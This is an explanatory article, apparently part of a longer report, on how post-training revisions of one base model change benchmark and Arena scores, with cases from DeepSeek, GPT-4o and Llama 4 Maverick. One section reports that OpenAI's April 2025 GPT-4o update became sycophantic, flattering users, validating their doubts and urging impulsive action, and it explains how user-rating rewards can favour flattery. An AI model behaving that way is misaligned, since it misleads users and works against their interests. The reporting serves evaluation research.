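Ai2 changed much less between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think. It kept the base and the earlier post-training stages and only extended the reinforcement learning, with more passes over the same data. Ai2 reported gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer.

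The Olmo 3.1 comparison isolates the effect of longer training more clearly than any of DeepSeek's, because neither a new algorithm nor new data can explain the gain. DeepSeek used both more computing power and better algorithms for R1-0528, so its scores cannot show how much each contributed.

Ai2 extended the run that had gone best so far, so the gain may be slightly larger than extending an average run would have produced.

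### DeepSeek's revisions of 2026

DeepSeek pretrained the base for V4-Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens and made separate specialists from it for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then merged them into one model through distillation, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes. The merged model wrote its own answers to the training prompts, and training corrected those answers using the specialists. The specialists came from the same base as the merged model, so they had no better pretraining to pass on.

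The July revision raised the score on all nine agent tests, by between 9 and 47 points, in DeepSeek's results, which Crusoe's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reproduces. V4-Flash-0731 also beat the preview of V4-Pro on all nine, although V4-Pro uses almost four times as many parameters per token. On these tasks, better post-training more than made up for a much smaller base.

V4-Flash-0731 improved most on DeepSWE, from the preview's 7.3% to 54.4%. The V4-Pro preview scored only 12.8% on DeepSWE but 72.1% on Terminal-Bench, so both previews may have lacked a specific skill that DeepSWE requires, or may have worked poorly with the scaffold. DeepSeek tested V4-Flash-0731 on coding tasks in its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, with only a shell and a file editor. Its note on the test conditions mentions only the new version, so it is unclear whether the preview ran in the same scaffold. Two of the nine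 tests are internal to DeepSeek, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

Artificial Analysis tested both versions independently and measured a gain of 17 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 20.9 in DeepSeek's results. Both testers scored the preview at about 62%, but DeepSeek's score for the new version was nearly 4 points higher. DeepSeek's scaffold may suit the new version better than the preview, although sampling error could also explain a difference of this size.

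On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks that ranks models by pairwise comparison, the rating rose from 1189 to 1559. If the ratings use the usual 400-point scale, graders would prefer the new version's work over the old version's about 89% of the time. Gains were smaller on tests that depend less on acting over many steps. Artificial Analysis found a rise of 5 points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

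Recall again stayed the same, with both versions answering 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. But the new version's hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, fell to 84%. On 100 questions, the new version would therefore give about 53 wrong answers and decline 10. The preview's index of −23 (correct answers minus wrong ones) implies about 60 wrong answers and only 3 refusals. The revision made the model somewhat more willing to decline without measurably changing what it knew. R1-0528's lower SimpleQA score could reflect a similar change in behaviour, though its share of correct answers fell too.

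In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro-0813 scored 87.9% on Terminal-Bench, 15.8 points higher than its preview's 72.1%. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that other testers using different scaffolds measured lower scores for the same model, 78.7% at Artificial Analysis and 54.7% at Vals AI. The highest and lowest of these three scores differ by 33 points, about twice the improvement DeepSeek measured. Published weights remove much of the uncertainty about which model a tester used, but they do not make results from different scaffolds comparable.

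The V4 family also includes a model with a new base. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, new pretraining methods and 552 billion parameters, up from V4-Flash's 284 billion. DeepSeek also scaled up its reinforcement learning, so V4.1-Flash's lead over earlier models combines the effects of the new base and the new post-training.

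## GPT-4o snapshots whose Arena and benchmark scores diverged

Most scores rose together across DeepSeek's revisions, but those of OpenAI's GPT-4o diverged. In the six months after its release in May 2024, Arena's visitors came to prefer the newer versions, while scores on some benchmarks fell. That these versions share a base is again only an inference.

OpenAI released two series of GPT-4o versions. Developers could use three dated snapshots through the API, from May, August and November 2024. ChatGPT users got other versions, which OpenAI replaced every few weeks or months until it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. From August 2024, developers could also use the current ChatGPT version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it risky to build on.

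Most published benchmark scores are for the dated snapshots, while the highest Arena scores are for ChatGPT versions, so a comparison that mixes the two may be comparing different models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says each ChatGPT update involves new post-training, often combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. This makes a shared base plausible for most versions, but it doesn't rule out extra mid-training.

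### Benchmark scores of the dated snapshots

OpenAI tested all three snapshots with the same one-line system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant."

| Test | May | August | November | August to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.7 | −3.0 |
| GPQA | 49.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 | −7.1 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 75.9 | 68.5 | −7.4 |
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| MGSM | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 | +0.3 |
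| DROP | 83.7 | 79.8 | 81.5 | +1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 38.8 | −1.3 |

The August snapshot scored slightly higher than May's on MMLU and GPQA and lower on DROP. The November snapshot scored lower than May's on MMLU, GPQA and MATH, and its scores on the other four tests were close to August's.

The fall on MATH is the clearest. If OpenAI used the full test for both snapshots, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, an eighth of the fall. But OpenAI used a 500-problem version from o1 onwards, and a preview of o1 had come out that September, so it may have used that version for the November snapshot. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points, still less than a third of the fall. The November snapshot's score of 68.5 is even below the 70.2 of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model.

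The 7-point fall on GPQA is less certain. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference would again be about 5 points. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 49.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, but even then the fall might not be statistically significant.

### Arena's record

The best-known account of the divergence is Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o*. Coagulopath compares an Arena score of 1285 for the first GPT-4o with 1360 for gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and attributes the rise to "aggressive human preference-hacking". The post also equates the 75-point gap with a 70% preference rate, but the correct figure is about 61%.

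The 1360 score belongs to a ChatGPT version. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) reproduces Arena's announcement, in which "ChatGPT-4o (20241120)" has a score of 1361. The September version's score below comes from mathewhe's *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores*. The other scores come from a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face and from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024).

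| Version | Track | Arena score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | API snapshot | 1285 | April 2025 |
| 6 August 2024 | API snapshot | 1265 | April 2025 |
| 8 August 2024 | ChatGPT | 1314 | August 2024 |
| 3 September 2024 | ChatGPT | 1338 | Autumn 2024 |
| 20 November 2024 | ChatGPT | 1361 | November 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | ChatGPT | 1375 | April 2025 |
| 26 March 2025 | ChatGPT | 1406 | April 2025 |

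OpenAI released the November model under both API names on the same day, so the dated snapshot and the ChatGPT version may have had identical weights. But Arena does not seem to have rated the dated snapshot. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, the May and August snapshots rank 71st and 77th, and the November one does not appear in the first 160 places. The distinction can matter, because the August ChatGPT version scored 49 points higher than the August API snapshot even though their dates are only two days apart.

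The November version led its direct predecessor in ChatGPT by 23 points, far fewer than 75. A 23-point lead corresponds to a preference rate of about 53%. Its score in creative writing, which OpenAI had stressed in its announcement, rose 37 points, from 1365 to 1402. None of the seven benchmarks in OpenAI's table tests creative writing, so some of the divergence may reflect a real improvement that the benchmarks did not measure.

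The September ChatGPT version is better evidence of a divergence because both kinds of score belong to the same model. Its Arena score was 73 points above the August API snapshot's, which means voters would have chosen it over the snapshot about 60% of the time. Neither of two benchmarks showed a clear improvement. According to figures that Coagulopath collected, the ChatGPT version scored 54.3 on LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, and the August snapshot scored 56.0. On a coding test from Aider, a programming tool, the ChatGPT version scored 72.2% and the August snapshot 71.4%.

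The scores also diverged in the opposite direction between the May and August API snapshots, with MMLU and GPQA rising while the Arena score fell by 20 points. The margin of error on each Arena score is only 3 points either way, so voters did like the August snapshot less.

OpenAI chose at least one of the ChatGPT updates for its popularity. OpenAI wrote in the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer the new version, that it was not a new frontier-class model, and that the company could not explain exactly how the model's answers differed. Choosing updates this way is likely to raise a model's Arena score, whether or not the model gets better at mathematics.

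Arena's ranking with style control still had the November version in first place, but according to the blog, its score dropped by about 50 points while those of most older GPT-4 models rose. If the May snapshot's score did not fall, the adjusted gap was 25 points or less, which means voters preferred the November version at most 54% of the time. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures. Arena has since published its full leaderboard history, with and without style control, which would allow a more exact calculation.

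Scores from different dates also need careful comparison. Between April and October 2025, the March 2025 version's score rose from 1406 to 1440, and that of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rose from 1398 to 1441. Both names still referred to the same models, so the scale had shifted. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that during the summer the site removed many repeated prompts and changed how it weighted votes. Comparing scores from November 2024 and April 2025 is safer, because the May snapshot scored 1285 on both dates. But the 1361 score came from about 8,000 votes during a week of anonymous testing before release. Since September 2025, LMArena has labelled such scores preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

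### Why evaluators disagreed about the November snapshot

Artificial Analysis tested the November API snapshot within a day of its release. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024), the snapshot scored 71 on the overall quality index, down from August's 77 and level with GPT-4o mini. Its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12 points and its MATH score by 9.

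Artificial Analysis's later figures are quite different. LLMBase's *GPT-4o (Nov '24) vs. GPT-4o (March 2025, chatgpt-4o-latest)* reproduces them for the November snapshot, and Design for Online's *OpenAI* for the August one. Epoch AI ran its own tests, which appear in Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. The table compares the four sets of GPQA results:

| Source of GPQA score | May | August | November | August to November |
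|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 | −7.1 |
| Artificial Analysis, at launch | – | 51 | 39 | −12 |
| Artificial Analysis, later | – | 52.1 | 54.3 | +2.2 |
| Epoch AI | 49 | 49 | 48 | −1 |

The evaluators report similar scores for the May and August snapshots. Their scores for the November snapshot range from 39% to 54.3%, and Artificial Analysis reported both figures.

Randomness in the model's answers is unlikely to explain a 15-point range. Even if every answer were a coin toss, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Something about the test or how OpenAI ran the model had probably changed.

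Answer extraction is one possible explanation for the divergence. In a typical GPQA test, the model writes out its reasoning and a program searches the text for the chosen letter. If a new snapshot puts the letter in bold or words its last line differently, the program may miss a correct answer. A footnote to the GPQA column in OpenAI's own table mentions a small change to the search pattern, so OpenAI had needed to adjust this step. An update aimed at making the writing more natural could easily have changed the format of answers. The June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot had a similar change in format when it began wrapping its code in formatting marks.

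Prompts could have a similar effect. A brief prompt might lead one snapshot to reason at length and another to answer almost immediately. This could also explain why OpenAI's MATH scores fell in November while those on the easier MGSM problems did not change. Comparing the lengths of the answers would test this. A fault in OpenAI's servers on launch day could also be the cause, but the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

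The evidence for a decline in mathematics is more consistent. OpenAI measured a fall of 7.4 points between August and November. Artificial Analysis measured a fall of 9 points at launch and 3.6 points in its later figures, from 79.5% to 75.9% on the 500-problem test. Epoch AI's score on the hardest MATH problems fell from 53% to 50%. The two smaller falls could be due to chance, but all four measurements show a decline. In Artificial Analysis's later programming results, the two snapshots scored almost the same, 31.7% and 30.9% on LiveCodeBench and 33.1% and 33.3% on SciCode. The November snapshot was probably somewhat worse at mathematics than the August one, but the apparent collapse on GPQA was most likely caused by a problem with the launch-day test.

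### Whether the November snapshot was a smaller model

The November snapshot's speed also made Artificial Analysis suspect a downgrade. It generated roughly 180 tokens per second at launch, compared with about 80 for the August snapshot. OpenAI's models often ran faster on launch day, probably because the company had set aside extra capacity, but Artificial Analysis had not seen a doubling before. It concluded that the new snapshot was probably a smaller model and, since OpenAI had not lowered the price, advised developers to test it carefully before switching.

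The November snapshot remained fast after launch day. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives two later readings, 150 and 187 tokens per second. LLMBase, however, lists 102 tokens per second for the November snapshot, only slightly more than the 97 that Design for Online gives for August's. Speeds also vary with how many people are using the service, so readings from different days are weak evidence of a difference between the snapshots.

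SimpleQA provides better evidence, and it points the other way. Small models tend to do badly on this test of factual recall, even when they reason well:

| Model | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August snapshot | 53.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, November snapshot | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| o4-mini | 77.6 | 20.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini almost matched GPT-4.1 on GPQA but answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o's base with a much smaller one, the SimpleQA score should have fallen a lot, but it fell by 1.3 points, about the size of the sampling error. The knowledge cutoff also stayed at October 2023.

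These results don't exclude a milder change. OpenAI could have quantised the model, pruned it lightly, or made it use fewer parameters per token while keeping the total about the same. Any of these could have increased the speed and lowered the MATH score without removing much factual knowledge.

If OpenAI made the network smaller, the snapshots do not share the same base, and the 7.4-point fall on MATH combines the loss from compression with the effect of the new post-training, which might even have been positive. If the network was unchanged, the new post-training caused the fall, perhaps because OpenAI gave more weight to writing and less to mathematics. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so neither explanation is certain.

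### The March 2025 version

Arena and benchmark scores both rose with the March 2025 version of ChatGPT. Its Arena score of 1406 was 31 points above January's, which implies that voters would prefer it to the January version about 54% of the time. The score was based on only 4,080 votes, but the rise is well outside the margins of error.

Heavier formatting probably doesn't explain the divergence, because OpenAI described the new version as slightly more concise, with fewer emojis and fewer levels of headings and lists. The new version also ranked second on the April 2025 Arena leaderboard both with and without style control.

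The benchmark gains in Artificial Analysis's figures, as LLMBase reproduces them, are much larger than the changes among the 2024 snapshots:

| Test | November API snapshot | March ChatGPT version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 54.3 | 65.5 | +11.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.8 | 80.3 | +5.5 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 75.9 | 89.3 | +13.4 |
| AIME, earlier problems | 15.0 | 32.7 | +17.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.0 | 25.7 | +19.7 |
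| LiveCodeBench | 30.9 | 42.5 | +11.6 |
| SciCode | 33.3 | 36.6 | +3.3 |

The gain on MATH is more than five times its standard error, and the gain on GPQA is a little over twice its own. The size of the GPQA gain depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from the launch-day score of 39%, the March result would look like a gain of 26.5 points.

These gains can't all be credited to the March update, because the table omits the January version. OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that the January update had already improved GPQA, MATH and MMLU scores. It also said that update moved the training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, which suggests further pretraining or a new base. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (March 2025, chatgpt-4o-latest)* still lists an October 2023 cutoff for the March version, but OpenAI is in a better position to know.

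The comparison between November and March therefore probably includes a change to the base model. January and March are a better pair for estimating the effect of post-training, because OpenAI's March notes mention no newer data, but the Arena gain is the only result available for that pair. OpenAI said it would bring the March improvements to a dated API model within weeks. Its benchmark table includes no GPT-4o snapshot later than November 2024, and OpenAI stopped updating the table for new models in July 2025.

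### The update OpenAI withdrew

The next ChatGPT update went out on 24 and 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the result depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed, in its early assessment, that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

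An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.86 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. With both signals unchanged, training starts to favour flattery once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

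Other parts of the update may have contributed. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Because OpenAI mentioned fresher data, the update may have changed more than the post-training.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In A/B tests, the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

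The offline scores were good, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the A/B tests would have recorded that as an improvement. The tests' side-by-side comparisons, which resemble Arena's votes, could also have rewarded agreeable answers.

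In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy an encouraging reply and later regret following its advice, but the rating records only the first reaction. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.

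Late on Sunday 27 April, before restoring the previous version, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. A tester who used ChatGPT on Saturday and again early on Monday could have seen quite different behaviour from the same weights.

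## How answer style affects Arena scores

An Arena vote records someone's first reaction to an answer, as did the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update. Voters usually have no answer key. Correctness influences their choices, but so do length, layout and tone. A company can change all three in post-training without improving its model's mathematics or programming, so part of the gap between two snapshots' Arena scores may come from presentation.

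### How style control works

LMSYS (2024) introduced style control in August 2024, when many people were puzzled that the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

The method extends the logistic regression that produces the ordinary Arena score. It has four steps:

1. For each battle, record which model was on the left, which was on the right and which one won.
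2. Give every model a strength, β. The difference between two models' strengths is the log-odds of a win, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds.
3. Add four terms for differences in style between the two answers: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each term has its own weight, γ.
4. Find the strengths and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable.

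The full equation is

log-odds(left wins) = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where z₁ to z₄ are the four style differences. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Arena regression. With them, β estimates how well a model would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

Li and colleagues measure the length difference relative to the combined length of both answers:

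z₁ = (length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

A voter will hardly notice the difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a 40-token answer looks much longer than a 20-token one. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but z₁ is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

The regression can separate the effect of answer length from model strength because the difference in length varies from battle to battle. Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B but sometimes writes shorter ones. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes part of A's success to length.

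In an invented example, a new snapshot leads its predecessor on the same base by 75 points, which is 0.43 in log-odds. Its answers average 600 tokens and the old snapshot's 400, so z₁ is 0.2. If the weight on length is 1.25, length accounts for 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.18 equals about 32 points. Voters would choose the new snapshot about 55% of the time if both wrote answers of equal length, down from about 61%.

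Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had much smaller effects. Their analysis does not establish why. Part of the reason may be statistical, because long answers tend to contain more headers and lists, which leaves the formatting terms little to explain once length is in the regression. Longer answers also often include extra content, such as an example or a step that a shorter answer omits.

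After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

### Model revisions before and after the adjustment

A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from spring 2025 lists each model's rank with and without style control. It includes several pairs of releases that share a base or probably do:

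| Model | Arena score | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1268 | 39 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1283 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1318 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1370 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1250 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1256 | 51 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1248 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 1269 | 37 | 57 |

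Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by about 16 places with the adjustment, so the October version's lead barely changed. Style, at least as Arena measures it, doesn't seem to explain that lead. But the lead was small, at 15 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 52%. The same upgrade added 15.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Arena's visitors, like Anthropic's own raters, mostly judge short conversations.

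DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 52 Arena points higher than V3, which means voters would prefer it about 57% of the time. Its lead was just as large in the ranking that adjusts for answer style, and it also did better than V3 on benchmarks.

Nemotron, which NVIDIA made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, is the exception. The extra training put it 21 points and 19 places ahead of Meta's version. With style control, it fell 20 places and finished only six places ahead. Much of what voters liked about NVIDIA's version was probably the length and formatting of its answers. Ranks are a coarse measure, though, because many models in this part of the table have almost the same score.

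### Tone, emoji and the current default ranking

By spring 2025, newer models had become noticeably more cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, added the number of emojis and the tone of the replies as features in the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and was instructed to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

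Arena reports that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer one that does.

These win rates do not account for model strength. If the best models also wrote the most positive replies, positive replies would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone. The regression does account for strength, and positive tone still had a strong effect, even when Arena left out the formatting terms. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

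The adjustment for tone would catch only some kinds of sycophancy. A gushing reply counts as very positive, but a model can also endorse a user's mistaken belief in a neutral tone.

Arena's default text ranking in 2026 appears to be the style-controlled one. When LMArena launched a search ranking in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently there and made the unadjusted method the default, which implies that its chat ranking already used style control by default. A 2026 bug report, *Text style control is out of sync*, also suggests this. In it, andreferretti complained that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the dataset. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Default scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore measure different things, and anyone comparing two snapshots should use the same version for both.

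Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other influences. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick

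Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of two related models with very different Arena scores. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", according to the announcement quoted by Willison. That score put the experimental version in second place, but developers could only download a different version.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Models around that position scored about 1270 to 1285 in the leaderboard copy from just before the launch, so the gap between the two versions was roughly 140 points. With that gap, voters would choose the experimental version over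 the released one about 70% of the time.

The two versions probably share a base. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a Meta spokesperson described the experimental model as "a chat optimized version we experimented with". In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena called it a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Both descriptions suggest different post-training on one base, but neither identifies the base. Meta published only the released version's weights, so outsiders could not compare the two networks directly.

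If the base was the same, the gap of about 140 points is an estimate of how much post-training can move an Arena score when a company aims for votes. It is almost three times the gain from DeepSeek's V3-0324 revision.

With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. The difference between 1417 and 1307 doesn't measure the style effect, because the adjustment also changes other models' scores. A fall of three places is surprisingly small if length and formatting were the version's main advantage. The version may have been better at conversation in ways unrelated to formatting, or voters may have responded to features the adjustment didn't cover. The later adjustment for emojis and tone lowered its rank, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

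Style control may also have raised the released version's rank. If that version wrote shorter answers than its rivals, the adjustment would have raised its score, and the adjusted gap between the two versions would be smaller than the gap between fifth and 32nd place.

The released version of Maverick did better on benchmarks than on Arena. It scored 49 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked above it on Arena. Formatting also affected the benchmark scores. When Artificial Analysis began accepting answers worded as "The best answer is A" on multiple-choice tests, that change alone raised the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 and Maverick from 49 to 50. A similar mismatch between answer wording and the scoring program could have caused the low GPQA score that Artificial Analysis first reported for the November 2024 GPT-4o snapshot.

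LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to revise the policy. Under the April 2026 version, a company can still put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, but it must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. The company must also release the model to the public within two weeks of the score's publication.

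### Testing many variants in private

Meta had tested other models on Arena before the launch. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the main site between January and March 2025, and another 16 on the ranking for models that accept images. They counted ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main site. At the end of development, a company typically has several candidates of similar overall quality that differ in their post-training, and private testing shows which of them voters like most.

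Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tested the effect with Cohere's models. Besides the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, they entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error are around 20 to 30 points, so the 38-point gap is only just statistically significant.

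They also simulated the advantage of choosing the best of many variants, and put it at about 50 points for 20 variants in one part of the paper and about 100 points for ten in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the paper's team chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

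The two sides are largely measuring different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company tests 27 copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will on average be about two standard errors, or 10 points, too high. This excess is due to luck and gradually disappears as new votes come in. Suppose instead that the variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner will be about 40 points more popular than the average variant, and nearly all of that lead will remain however many new votes are added.

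LMArena considers the second effect a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the goal is popularity. But in a same-base comparison, part of the Arena gain then comes from searching for the variant voters like most. If the variants differ mainly in style, the search will mainly select for style. Willison made a related criticism of LMArena's first reply, arguing that keeping the losing scores secret encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how well they are doing at building useful models.

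Luck may have contributed to Maverick's score. At launch, the experimental version was 11 points ahead of the March 2025 version of ChatGPT, which scored 1406. In LMArena's sample results without style control, based on votes released that July, the experimental version was 11 points behind. This 22-point shift is somewhat larger than sampling error would usually produce. A lucky first score would explain it, but so would a change in the prompts or the voters.

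Arena's policy still allows companies to test several variants in private. In its reply, LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment and said that any developer could do the same, subject to capacity. Labelling early scores as preliminary addresses the role of luck, but companies can still choose the variant that voters like most.

### Training on Arena data

Companies also receive prompts from Arena when their models take part in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena disputed an earlier version of these shares and put open models at 40.9%. The open-weight and fully open-source shares add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement was mostly about which models to count as open.

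Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. In almost 200,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts each month were duplicates. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

To measure the value of such data, the team ran a small same-base experiment. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter Cohere base three times, with the same number of steps and the same batch size. Only the share of Arena data in the training mix differed:

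| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. A model judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 205 points on Arena's scale. MMLU scores fell slightly.

The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test while its factual knowledge stays about the same. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from style. The model may also have learned from Arena data how to handle the topics and types of request that Arena's visitors favour, which would be a real but narrow gain in ability. Repeating the comparison with answer length held equal would help separate this gain from the effect of style.

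LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the result is not evidence about the live site. This objection is partly right. ArenaHard's model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing many different models. A model trained to score well with the judge, in this case the November 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, might gain much less with human voters.

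### Model judges and human voters

Developers often use models as judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. The styles these models rate highly may differ from the ones Arena's visitors prefer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) examines one such test, AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge was known to favour longer answers. The paper corrects for this with a method similar to style control. It fits a regression to the judge's decisions, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, then predicts what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

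Arena had not yet introduced style control when the paper appeared, so the human votes in that comparison still included any preference for long answers. Removing the effect of length from the judge's decisions nevertheless brought them closer to the human ranking, probably because the judge had favored long answers more than people did.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025), compared model judges' preferences with results on a large collection of tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and found no correlation. The judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety. Supervised fine-tuning affected the test results more than preference training did, with the amount and variety of data mattering most.

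These results are about model judges and are only weak evidence of how people vote. But they matter for post-training, because a developer who uses a model judge to choose between recipes, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, may train the judge's preferences into the next snapshot. Human voters could then like that snapshot less than the judge did.

### How much of a style effect to remove

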